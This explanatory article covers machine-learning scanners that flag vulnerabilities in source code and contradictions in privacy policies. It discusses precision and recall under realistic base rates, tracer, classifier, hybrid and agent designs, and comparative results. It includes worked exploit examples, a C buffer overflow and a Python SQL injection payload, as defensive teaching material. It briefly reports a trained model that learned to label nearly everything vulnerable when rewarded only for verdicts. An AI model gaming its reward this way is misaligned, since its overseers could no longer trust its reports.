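# Machine-learning tools that scan source code and policy documents for safety concerns

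## What the scanners look for and how their accuracy is measured

Machine-learning scanners read source code or written documents and report passages that may be a safety concern. Software firms run them on programs, and researchers run them on privacy policies. The same approach extends to laws and to the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. A finding consists of a reported passage and the reason for flagging it, and it remains a candidate until someone has checked it. The most important measures of a scanner's accuracy are how many of its candidates are confirmed as real problems and how many real problems it misses. The second number is much harder to measure, and for some kinds of concern nobody can measure it at all.

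### An example from code and one from a document

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, use a small function in the C language as their running example. Its core is three lines:

```c
char buf[64];
size_t len = read_len(src);
memcpy(buf, src + 4, len);
```

The first line reserves 64 bytes of memory. The second reads the record's stated length from the incoming data, and the third copies that many bytes into the reserved space. The program never checks whether the stated length is more than 64. An attacker who sends a record with a stated length of 65,535 makes the program write far past the end of the reserved space and overwrite adjacent memory. Adding one line that rejects any length above 64 fixes the problem. A flaw that an attacker could use, like this one, is called a vulnerability. A good scanner would flag the third line and give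 the missing check as the reason.

The document example comes from *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019), which examined the privacy policy of a popular recipe app. The policy says "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users," but later says "We may collect your email address", for purposes such as answering inquiries. Most readers would call that a contradiction, but the developer apparently did not, because they did not count an email address as personal information. The finding therefore depends on how personal information is defined, and it can't be checked by running the policy, as one might run a program to see whether it crashes.

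### Five kinds of concern

The phrase "safety concern" covers at least five different things, and the evidence that would confirm a finding differs for each.

The C function contains an accidental vulnerability, and Nong and colleagues rank the possible evidence for such a flaw by strength. A label records only that somebody thought the function vulnerable. A patch shows that a developer tried to fix the problem, though some of the changed lines may be unrelated to security. An input that triggers the fault when the program runs is the strongest evidence, since anyone can repeat the test. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also requires that the repaired version behave differently on the same input, and that the fault trace back to the flagged function rather than to a neighbouring function or the test itself. A lack of warnings from a scanner is much weaker evidence that code is secure.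 *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security from the absence of warnings and requires that the check match the threat. For example, a detector of memory errors cannot determine whether one customer can open another customer's records.

Deliberately malicious content does what its author intended rather than containing a mistake, so Lin and colleagues list malware analysis separately from vulnerability detection. The content may be a software package that copies passwords to a stranger's server, or a harmful line in an agent skill (a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task). Confirming a finding means running the content in isolation and comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do. Because legitimate software can behave in similar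 ways, as when a backup tool uploads files, the case for malice usually has to rest on a mismatch between behavior and purpose or on signs of concealment.

Checking whether a document breaches an outside rule requires comparing it with the rule. For example, Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, obliges companies to tell people how they collect and process personal data. A finding that a policy omits a required disclosure is right if the duty applies to the company and the disclosure appears nowhere in the policy. Both can be hard to determine. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that some duties are conditional, such as the duty to identify the recipients of personal data, which applies only if the company shares the data. A policy can also meet a requirement by implication.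 For example, a policy that promises to verify people's identity before granting them access to their data in effect tells them that they have access.

Andow and colleagues define contradictions within a text exactly, by reducing each statement to who receives the data, whether that party collects it, and what the data is. Two statements conflict when one affirms collection and the other denies it for the same or overlapping parties and data. The party in one statement can be the same as, narrower than or broader than the party in the other, and so can the data, which gives nine combinations. Five count as logical contradictions, including that of the recipe app, which denies collecting a broad category of data and then collects a member of it. The other four are "narrowing definitions", such as collecting personal information but not email addresses, which a human reads as an ordinary exception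 but which may confuse a program. A logical contradiction is only a candidate until an analyst has read the surrounding text and found nothing that reconciles the two statements.

The remaining category is a missing or weak safeguard, where there is no offending passage to flag. In the C function, the missing safeguard is the length check, and an attack proves that it was needed, but documents offer no such proof. Suppose an AI developer promises in its safety framework (its policy for limiting severe risks from its models) to test for a dangerous capability, but never states what happens if a model has it. A reviewer who flags this must first search the company's other documents for the missing commitment, then argue that a sound framework would contain one. If a law or published standard requires the commitment, the omission breaches that rule and the finding is easier to settle. Otherwise,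 the finding is a judgement about adequacy, and competent people may disagree.

### From hand-written rules to agents

The oldest scanners use static analysis, which examines code without running it. Traditionally, experts write rules for known classes of problem, such as untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*). The rules take a lot of labour to maintain and tend to miss problems their writers did not foresee. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *VulDeePecker*, instead trained a neural network on 61,638 code fragments, 17,725 of them vulnerable. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, trained a network on graphs of whole functions, which four security researchers had spent 600 hours labelling. Tools that scan documents changed in a similar way. Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues (2018), in *Polisis*,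 trained classifiers on 115 privacy policies that law students had annotated by hand. PolicyLint, which combined grammatical patterns with a trained recogniser for data types and companies, flagged logical contradictions in 14.2% of the policies of 11,430 apps.

Language models, trained on large amounts of text and code, removed much of the need for a separate tool for every task. Researchers at first gave them one function at a time and asked whether it was vulnerable. Newer scanners are often agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools, for instance to search an entire project's files. General models have also outperformed specialised document tools, at least in small tests. When Aryal and colleagues ran PolicyLint on ten app policies collected in January 2026, it reported five contradictions, all false, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found real ones in the same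 texts.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Evaluators score a scanner by comparing its findings with reference labels, which usually come from human experts. Each item falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), real problems that the scanner flagged; false positives (FP), sound items that it flagged; false negatives (FN), real problems that it missed; and true negatives (TN), sound items that it did not flag.

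If a scanner with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% checks 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, it flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 sound ones. A reviewer then has 585 findings to check, of which about 15% are real.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
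| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 495 / 585 = 84.6% |

The false positive rate divides the 495 false alarms by the number of sound functions, giving 5%, while the false discovery rate divides them by the number of findings, giving 85%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret such a figure, but the literature often uses these terms carelessly. Aryal and colleagues call precision the "true positive rate", a term that normally means recall. *RealVuln* (2026) gives a false positive rate of roughly 30% as the point at which developers stop trusting a tool, though developers experience the share of their alerts that are false, which is the false discovery rate.

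Precision depends on both the scanner and how common the flaws are. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). Every row below uses the same scanner.

| Vulnerable functions in 10,000 | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
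| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

With 100 flaws in 10,000 functions, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the findings to be real flaws.

Tests have often used conditions like those in the top row, but conditions in practice are closer to the lower rows. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) compared idealised test data, which had nearly one safe code change for each vulnerable one, with realistic data, where the ratio was 17 to 1 for the video software FFmpeg and 127 to 1 for the Linux kernel. A score that summarises precision across all levels of recall was 89% to 98% lower on the realistic data. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with Devign. About 47% of the functions in their data were vulnerable, and Devign's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 73%. On a sample with 10% vulnerable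 functions, it was 27%. The lower base rate explains most of that drop. Devign's scores on the balanced data imply a recall of about 81% and a false positive rate of about 35%. If those rates stayed the same, F1 would still fall to about 32% on the 10% sample.

Devign's accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, actually rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, which shows why accuracy is a poor guide. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one item in a hundred is vulnerable, so a model that labels every item secure is 99% accurate but useless. The scanner in the worked example has a lower accuracy, 95%, even though it finds 90 real flaws.

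F1 avoids that problem but gives missed flaws and false alarms equal weight. For production and high-risk software, RealVuln proposes F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. The worked example scores 26% on F1 and 61% on F3. Neither score includes the reviewers' time. Li, Jiang and colleagues needed more than 150 person-hours to inspect 355 warnings and work out why the false ones occurred, or about 25 minutes per warning. At that pace, the example's 495 false findings would take over 200 hours. Simple triage should be faster, but an organisation without the time for it will not benefit from the 90% recall.

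### Why recall is often unknowable

Recall is the share of all real flaws that a scanner finds, so measuring it requires knowing how many flaws exist. People who build an artificial test suite plant the flaws and can count them, but nobody can count all the flaws in live software. *SWE-Test* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for scoring recall against an "unknowable vulnerability set". Li, Jiang and colleagues did not try to measure recall for their 24 live projects, and instead reported the number of warnings and the false discovery rate in a sample.

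The usual substitute is recall on flaws that people have already found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used vulnerabilities that one organisation had confirmed through bug bounties, hired penetration testers and its own engineers, and acknowledged that each channel turns up some classes of flaw more than others. Being good at finding the other classes does not raise a scanner's score, and may lower it if correct warnings are counted as false. In their test on known flaws, Li, Jiang and colleagues counted certain warnings as false because they matched no known vulnerability, but conceded that some could in theory be real flaws that nobody had found before.

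*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways to estimate how many flaws have been missed. One is to plant flaws and see what share the testers find. The other is to have two teams search the same code separately and look at the overlap. This second method, the Lincoln index, comes from counting wild animals. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are common to both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. The calculation assumes independent searches and flaws that are all equally easy to find. If both teams find the same easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. This is a serious concern when the two searches are done by scanners built on similar language models.

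Drawing on the theory of computing, Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice. If so, recall is meaningful only relative to a stated list of vulnerabilities.

### Why labels for documents are less certain

Labels in code datasets are often wrong. Many large datasets start from security fixes and mark every function that a fix touched as vulnerable, including functions that the developer changed only to keep the rest consistent. Even Devign's 600 hours went into judging the fixes, and the functions were labeled accordingly. In a later audit that Zhang and Chen cite, only 47 of 100 sampled functions were actually vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) found that between 25% and 60% of the "vulnerable" labels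 were right in benchmarks without manual checks. The "non-vulnerable" label is even less reliable, since it usually means only that nobody has recorded a flaw, according to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023). Even when the label is correct, a model can flag a vulnerable function for the wrong reason, which *DREA* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". At the rate it reports, only 36 of 80 apparent detections would come with sound reasoning.

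Wrong vulnerability labels can be corrected by running the code. Zhang and Chen had agents rebuild the old programs and attack all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three popular datasets. The attacks confirmed 57.2% of the labels and led to corrections for 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided because a failed attack does not prove that a function is safe. Two reviewers who did not know the agents' decisions then agreed with at least 90% of a sample of the confirmed labels.

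Reviewers who disagree about code can run it, but privacy lawyers who disagree about a policy can only reread the text or wait for a court to rule. TikTok's policy, for example, denies sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" but elsewhere describes sharing information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues accepted this as a real contradiction because advertising might include the behavioural kind. A lawyer for the company could reply that the specific denial limits the general permission, and no test input can show which reading is right. Agreement among experts doesn't settle the question either, although they often agree. The annotators of the Polisis training policies reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.76 on two central categories, higher than the 0.36 to 0.55 between Zhang and Chen's code audit and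 earlier manual labels.

Accuracy is easier to measure for some document tasks than for others. The GDPR requires a fixed list of disclosures, so Aryal and colleagues could write a full answer key for their ten policies and measure recall. They could not write one for contradictions, so two of them judged each reported pair by hand. Across two models and two prompts, they accepted 18 of 120 candidates. Only 3 of the 18 were reported under more than one combination of model and prompt, and the other 15 were spread across the combinations. By the logic of the Lincoln index, so little overlap suggests that the ten policies contain more contradictions that no model reported.

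## How a scanner gets from a text to a finding

Code scanners get from source code to a finding in one of four broad ways, and each way covers a different part of the program. A few lines of Python show the differences. They are adapted from *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a page in the documentation for CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool.

```python
url(r'^users/(?P<username>[^/]+)$', show_user)

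def show_user(request, username):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The first line makes the web framework run `show_user` whenever somebody visits an address such as `/users/alice`, with "alice" as the username. The function pastes that name into a database query, runs it and returns the first matching record. A visitor could attack this code with an SQL injection, for example by asking for the user `nobody' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after "nobody" closes the name early, and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns the first user in the table even though no user has that name.

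The safe version keeps a bare `%s` in the query and passes the username to `execute` as a separate argument, so the database library handles the quoting. If a developer adds just two characters, a quotation mark on each side of the `%s`, the code becomes vulnerable again because most libraries add their own quotation marks.

### Rule-based tracers

A rule-based tracer follows data through the program. Experts list the sources (where untrusted data enters), the sinks (where it can do damage), and the sanitizers (which make it harmless). The tool marks data from a source as tainted and carries the mark through assignments and other operations. If tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer, the tool reports a finding. In the snippet, the source is `username`, the string formatting passes the taint to `query`, and the sink is the first argument of `execute`. The finding includes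 this path, so a reviewer can check each step. The safe version passes the username as the second argument, which is not a sink, so the tool reports nothing.

CodeQL turns the program into a database and runs its rules as queries over it. Semgrep, a lighter tool, matches patterns in the code's structure. Its taint rules need only a pattern for the sources and another for the sinks. Semgrep's free version follows data only within a single function. If a developer moved the line that builds the query into a helper function, only the paid version could follow the username into the helper and back.

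Library calls are the main blind spot. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) explain in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that a tracer relies on hand-written summaries of how each library function passes data along, instead of reading the library's code. It treats a call without a summary as passing on nothing. If the developer built the query with a templating library that has no summary, the taint would stop there and the alert would vanish, although the attack would still work. A summary can also omit some of a function's outputs. A vanished alert is therefore weak evidence that somebody has fixed the flaw.

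Tracers also report paths that no attacker could use. If the routing line accepted only letters and digits, a quotation mark could never reach the function, but a tracer without a rule for such patterns would still report the path. Other flaws don't depend on the path the data takes. Even the safe version of `show_user` gives any user's record to anyone who asks. This is intended in a public staff directory but is a serious breach on a medical site, and no list of sources and sinks can distinguish the two.

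### Function classifiers

A function classifier reads one function at a time and scores how likely it is to be vulnerable. Devign works this way, as did the early experiments that gave language models a single function. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% framed the task this way.

A trained classifier would probably give `show_user` a high score, because vulnerable code often pastes user text into a query. But the routing line is outside the function, so the score would be the same even if the address accepted only letters and digits, which would make the attack impossible.

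This problem is common. Risse and colleagues examined functions from the most popular datasets and concluded that more than 90% could not be judged without further context. One of their examples, a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a number that its caller supplies. It crashes if that number is zero, but every caller might check for zero first. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 138 vulnerable functions and judged that 99 of them (72%) needed evidence from outside the function. That evidence was most often in another function that the vulnerable one called, and in about a fifth of cases it was in the caller's checks on the input. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Risse and colleagues also counted safe functions, and Claude was given a summary of the confirmed defect,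 which may make a function's own code look more revealing than it would to a scanner.

Risse and colleagues trained a simple model only on the number of times each word appeared in a function, and it did about as well as the leading detectors. Much of the classifiers' apparent skill may therefore have come from vocabulary that happens to be more common in the vulnerable examples. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding more of the surrounding code is not enough to solve the problem. A score alone also leaves the reviewer with most of the work, because it doesn't identify the line at fault or explain the reason.

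### Hybrids that generate the rules

A tracer fails when nobody has written the rule it needs. Language models are trained on many uses of common libraries, so they can often supply the missing rule, which a conventional tool can then apply to the whole project.

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, built such a system for Java. Given a project and one class of vulnerability, it works in four steps:

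1. CodeQL lists the external functions that the project calls, along with the parameters of its own public functions.
2. A language model labels the items on this list that could be sources or sinks for that class of vulnerability.
3. IRIS inserts the labels into a CodeQL query, and CodeQL traces the paths between them.
4. The model reads the code along each path and rejects the paths that look harmless. It has to write its explanation before its verdict. When it rejects a path, it also states whether the source or the sink was mislabelled, so that IRIS can discard other paths with the same mistake.

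According to IRIS's *Workflow*, the current version also has the model label functions that pass taint along. This more directly addresses the tracer's inability to follow taint through libraries.

A flaw in the scheduling library cron-utils shows why the labels matter. One of the library's functions copied user input into an error message, which a validation library then interpreted as code. CodeQL had specifications for more than 360 Java library modules, but not the ones needed to trace this flaw. With labels from a language model, CodeQL traced eight paths. The model then reviewed them, removing five false ones and keeping the real flaw. The same approach would help with the Python snippet if the project ran its queries through an obscure database wrapper that no CodeQL rule lists as a sink.

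The labels can be too broad, though. Li, Dutta and Naik note that a few hundred labels sometimes produce thousands of paths, so the findings depend heavily on the model's final review. Better labels also cannot help where the tracer loses track of the data, for example when a program writes user input to a file and later runs the file's contents.

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole checker, using a past bug fix as its example. One such fix concerned `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory in the Linux kernel and returns an empty pointer when it fails. The original code used the pointer without checking it. The model describes the general mistake behind the fix, plans how to detect it and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and related languages. The checker must flag the old code but not the repaired code. KNighter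 then runs it over the entire kernel, a second agent looks for false alarms among the results, and the model revises the checker accordingly.

Cost is the main reason for this indirect design. The kernel has more than 30 million lines, and `devm_kzalloc` alone appears over 7,000 times in about 5,400 files. Having a language model read every use would be expensive, whereas a finished checker runs on ordinary processors and can be rerun after each code change.

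A checker finds only what its pattern covers. Suppose a developer repairs `show_user`, and a KNighter-style system turns the repair into a checker for queries built with the `%` operator. The checker would find the same mistake elsewhere in the project but miss a query joined with `+`. Li, Jiang and colleagues found similar gaps in KNighter's real checkers. Some included the relevant functions, but their conditions did not match how the vulnerable code used those functions.

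Other hybrids differ in how much freedom they give the model. *Less Is More* (2026) places IRIS, where the model only supplies labels, at one end of the range and QLCoder, where it writes complete CodeQL queries, at the other. But QLCoder's developers found that letting the model compile and run queries without limit made the results worse, because it did so too often.

### Agents that explore the project

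An agent decides for itself what to read next. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three components. To find places where a program uses an empty pointer, the initiator lists every point where a pointer could become empty. The explorer has a language model analyse the function containing each point and record where the pointer could go. It moves on to another function only if the pointer could reach it. The validator then checks whether the steps in each path could happen in the stated order and whether all the conditions along the path could hold together. For example, it discards a path that requires the same setting to be both on and off.

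The explorer shows the model one function at a time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did poorly when given several at once. When Guo and colleagues gave it all five functions involved in a real bug, it reported that almost every pointer in them was empty.

General coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code follow instructions in plain English and can search a project, open files, run commands and edit code. They have no built-in procedure for finding vulnerabilities. An agent examining the Python snippet might search for `execute(`, open the file and notice the string formatting. It could then search for `show_user`, find the routing line and see that it accepts any text without a slash. This would lead the agent to the hypothesis that a quotation mark in the address changes the query. Before reporting it, the agent should look for anything that would prove it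 wrong, such as a filter that the site applies to every request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on worked examples produced by Claude Opus 4.7. For each example, Claude inspected a function, formed a hypothesis, queried a map of the project's code and tried to falsify the hypothesis before deciding. It could not call a function vulnerable without at least one attempt to show otherwise. The small model then practised on its own. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, it was more inclined to call everything vulnerable, including functions that developers had already repaired. Rewarding it for citing the right evidence as well reduced this tendency.

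An agent can in principle read everything in the project, including the configuration files and developers' comments that tracers usually ignore, but it misses whatever it doesn't open or fails to recognise. Li, Jiang and colleagues traced one failure to a file of more than 17,000 lines, in which the code reserved memory and never released it. Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, both ran text searches for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the project's own custom function, so neither reported the leak.

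Agents also give different answers on different runs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), an industry body, advises developers to repeat the search until new runs stop producing anything useful. It also recommends searching for candidates and validating them in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

### Confirming a finding by running the code

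All four designs can produce a candidate without running the program. Such a candidate is a prediction, and it may be wrong if any of its assumptions is false. For the snippet, those assumptions are that the routing line lets quotation marks through, that no filter removes them and that the database accepts the altered query. A language model can write an equally convincing explanation whether or not they are true.

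Running the code checks all the assumptions at once. The tester starts a copy of the site with an invented list of users and requests `nobody`, which should return nothing. The tester then requests `nobody' OR '1'='1`. If a user's record comes back, the injection works. Finally, the tester switches to the safe version and repeats the second request, which should now return nothing. The result does not depend on how the scanner came to flag the code.

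The test itself can still be wrong. An agent might call `show_user` directly and bypass a filter that protects the real site, or replace the database with a stand-in that behaves differently. A good test therefore attacks the program through the same entry point a real visitor would use.

In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, the scanner produced 585 findings, of which 90 were real. Suppose that testing reproduces 70% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. It then confirms 63 real flaws and about 5 false ones, which raises precision from 15% to 93%. But the confirmed list includes only 63 of the 100 flaws in the code, down from the 90 the scanner found. The other 27 are among the 517 unconfirmed findings, so an organisation that discards those findings will miss them.

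| | Findings | Real flaws among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Confirmed by a test | 68 | 63 | 93% |
| Not confirmed | 517 | 27 | 5% |

Several kinds of flaw tend to end up in the bottom row. A test covers only the paths that run. Yang and colleagues point out that some Linux drivers need particular hardware and that some configurations are hard to reproduce. Unfinished code may not compile at all, which is why RepoAudit's validator analyzes conditions instead of running the code. A flaw that depends on two operations overlapping by a fraction of a second may not appear in a thousand attempts.

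Other suspected flaws can't be confirmed or ruled out from the result of running the program, even when it runs without trouble. A test can show that one patient can open another's record, but whether that is a vulnerability depends on who is supposed to have access, which may be stated only in a policy or not written down at all. A program that lacks a safeguard, such as a log of who viewed which record, may show no visible fault on any input.

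Running code can also test a scanner's rules instead of the target program. *ARQ* (2026) has a language model write small example programs and runs them with checks that detect memory errors. The results guide changes to an existing CodeQL query. This makes the query more trustworthy, but its findings in a real project are still unconfirmed. All tests that run code need to be isolated from live systems, since a successful injection could delete real users' data. OpenSSF recommends a sandbox, human approval for risky actions and a way to shut the agent down.

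### From a privacy policy to a finding

Document scanners must also connect distant passages and work out what each term refers to. Aryal and colleagues give the example of a contradiction, like the recipe app's, between "we do not collect any personal information" and "we collect your email for correspondence". In a real policy the two statements may be thousands of words apart.

A scanner starts by splitting the policy into passages and recording where each one came from. If it separates the heading "We do not collect the following" from the list beneath it, the items lose the "not" that applies to them. A passage can also hold too much, since one very long sentence may permit several uses of data for several purposes. Even when the policy is split well, comparing every sentence with every other takes a lot of work. The ten app policies that Aryal and colleagues collected average about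 196 sentences, which makes roughly 19,000 possible pairs in a policy of average length.

Older tools made the comparison manageable with techniques such as semantic role labelling, which identifies who does what to whom in a sentence. For the two statements, it gives "company, does not collect, personal information" and "company, collects, email address". A program can then select only the pairs with the same actor and related data. A current language model can read the whole policy at once and skip this step, but then it leaves no record of which pairs it compared.

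Next, the scanner has to resolve defined terms and cross-references. As with the recipe app, the finding depends on whether an email address counts as personal information. PolicyLint and its successor PoliGraph decide this with an ontology, which maps kinds of data to broader categories. But the policy may have its own definition, which may limit personal information to names and government identity numbers. The first statement may also begin with "Except as described in section 4", and section 4 may be where the email addresses appear. A scanner that misses either passage will report a false contradiction. It must also keep track of who is acting. One of the models tested by Aryal and colleagues reported a conflict in WhatsApp's policy between a sentence that names the company's Irish branch as the provider for European users and another that directs privacy questions to the American branch.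 These sentences don't conflict, because the two companies have different roles.

The scanner then retrieves the rule that applies. This is a definition of "contradiction" if it is checking for contradictions, or the relevant article of the law if it is doing a legal check. Choosing a different rule can change the finding. If the policy's own definition of personal information excludes email addresses, the two statements are consistent with each other, but the definition may conflict with the law. PoliGraph checks for this kind of conflict by comparing a policy's categories with those in California's privacy act. It would flag a policy that describes IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) as non-personal, because the act classes them as personal information.

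Judging the passage against the rule works better with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. PolicyChecker, a tool for European data protection law, has separate criteria for mandatory disclosures, conditional disclosures and the legal basis for using the data. For the email example, a rubric might include PolicyLint's definition of a contradiction and a question about exceptions that could reconcile the two statements. Without explicit criteria, models tend to flag superficial differences. When Aryal and colleagues added PolicyLint's definition to a minimal prompt in January 2026, GPT-5.2's precision almost tripled but remained low. Adding criteria made little difference to the same model on the simpler task of checking for the disclosures that Article 13 of the GDPR requires.

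Finally, the scanner writes up the finding. A useful version would quote both statements with their section numbers, state that no definition or exception in the policy reconciles them, and conclude that the denial in the first is false if the second is true. A simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear in the policy, but it cannot check whether the scanner interpreted them correctly. A fluent explanation doesn't prove much either, and Aryal and colleagues judged each result without consulting the model's reasons. If the finding is that something is missing, it should list the places where the scanner looked.

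### Translating clauses into logic

Instead of asking a language model for a verdict, a scanner can have it translate the clauses into formal logic and leave the search for conflicts to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true. The email example needs three statements:

```text
For every d:  Personal(d) → not Collects(d)
Collects(email)
Personal(email)
```

The first line means that the company does not collect any personal data. Together with the third line, which defines an email address as personal information, it implies that the company does not collect email addresses. This contradicts the second line, and a solver finds the contradiction every time. Without the third line there is no conflict, because the solver can then treat an email address as non-personal. A reviewer can therefore see that the conflict depends on whether an email address is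 defined as personal information.

Lawyers have applied similar methods to statutes, where two readings of a clause can lead to different outcomes. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to help translate part of the US tax code into the logic language Prolog. They also describe two tools used by the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky. A reviewer looking for ambiguities in an existing law can use Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for circumstances in which two readings of a tax rule give different answers. A drafter who wants to remove ambiguities can use Catala, a programming language for legislation in which the programmer must decide in advance which rule takes priority when two might clash.

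As in IRIS, a language model interprets the wording and a conventional program does the exact reasoning, so both systems can go wrong when the model makes a mistake. If the policy reads "We do not collect personal information unless you contact us" and the model drops the last four words, the solver will produce a valid proof of a contradiction that the actual policy doesn't contain. Terms such as "reasonable" and "as necessary" cause more trouble, because translating them for the solver requires a precise meaning that the drafters may have deliberately avoided.

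Running the app would not settle the matter either. A tester could create an account, watch the network traffic and see an email address arrive at the company's server. That would prove that the company collects email addresses, which its policy already states, but not whether an email address counts as "personal information" as the first statement uses the term. A tester can check the `show_user` finding by seeing whether the database returns a record, but a finding about a policy usually depends on somebody's interpretation.

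## Code scanners tested on known flaws

Researchers can test code scanners on the thousands of flaws that developers have already fixed and documented. They restore a program to its state before a fix, run a scanner on it and count how many known flaws it reports. In a 2026 test of this kind, general coding agents found well over half of the flaws, far more than rule-based tools did. Agents do much worse when they must search a large project with few hints and a small budget. Language models that filter out another tool's false alarms usually discard some real flaws too.

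### Eleven tools and 265 flaws

Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 110 flaws in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws were memory leaks (the program never releases memory it reserved), uses of memory after its release, and uses of empty pointers. The Java flaws were leaks of resources such as open files, path traversals (an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder), and three kinds of injection.

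The two general agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five specialised tools were RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and InferROI. LLMDFA uses a language model to trace data from sources to sinks. InferROI uses one to identify where a program acquires and releases resources, then looks for paths that skip the release. The four traditional analysers were CodeQL, Semgrep, the Clang Static Analyzer and SpotBugs, a Java tool.

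Each tool was tested only on the types of flaw it supports, so the totals in the table vary. The results for the specialised tools are from runs with GPT-5.4. The last two columns come from a separate test on live projects.

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False findings, live C/C++ | False findings, live Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) | 74% | 82% |
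| Codex | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) | 9% | 32% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 (2%) | – | 95% | – |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% | – |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 (31%) | – | 79% |
| InferROI | – | 33 of 50 (66%) | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA | – | 1 of 39 (3%) | – | 100% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) | 100% | 93% |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 (15%) | – | 86% |
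| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – | 86% | – |

RepoAudit found 2 of the C/C++ flaws and Codex found 66, although both ran the same model. RepoAudit has the model describe paths through the code in a set format and then applies fixed logic to the descriptions, but these were often incomplete or in a form the next step couldn't read. In IRIS, a similar tool, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 reduced the number of warnings from 801 to 443, but also reduced the number of known flaws found from 43 to 33. KNighter found none of the known flaws, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because its checkers came from only 18 past fixes.

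The tools missed many flaws because they lacked information about a project's own functions. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave four tools a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project, then repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks. Claude Code's recall rose from 80% to 96%, Codex's from 68% to 90%, CodeQL's from 6% to 56% and RepoAudit's from zero to 48%. At least for leaks, a team may therefore gain more from writing such a list for its own code than from changing tools.

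They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between tools mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

### False alarms in live projects

The same eleven tools then scanned 24 live projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. Codex had the lowest false discovery rates, with 2 of 22 warnings false for C/C++ (9.09%) and 7 of 22 for Java (31.82%). These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the C/C++ rate runs from about 3% to 28%. Codex also did most of the labelling, including that of its own warnings. Li, Jiang and colleagues checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% of them right, but the labelling could still be biased in Codex's favour.

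By these labels, 28 of Claude Code's 131 warnings were real, compared with 35 of Codex's 44. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, so part of the difference may come from how much each checked before reporting.

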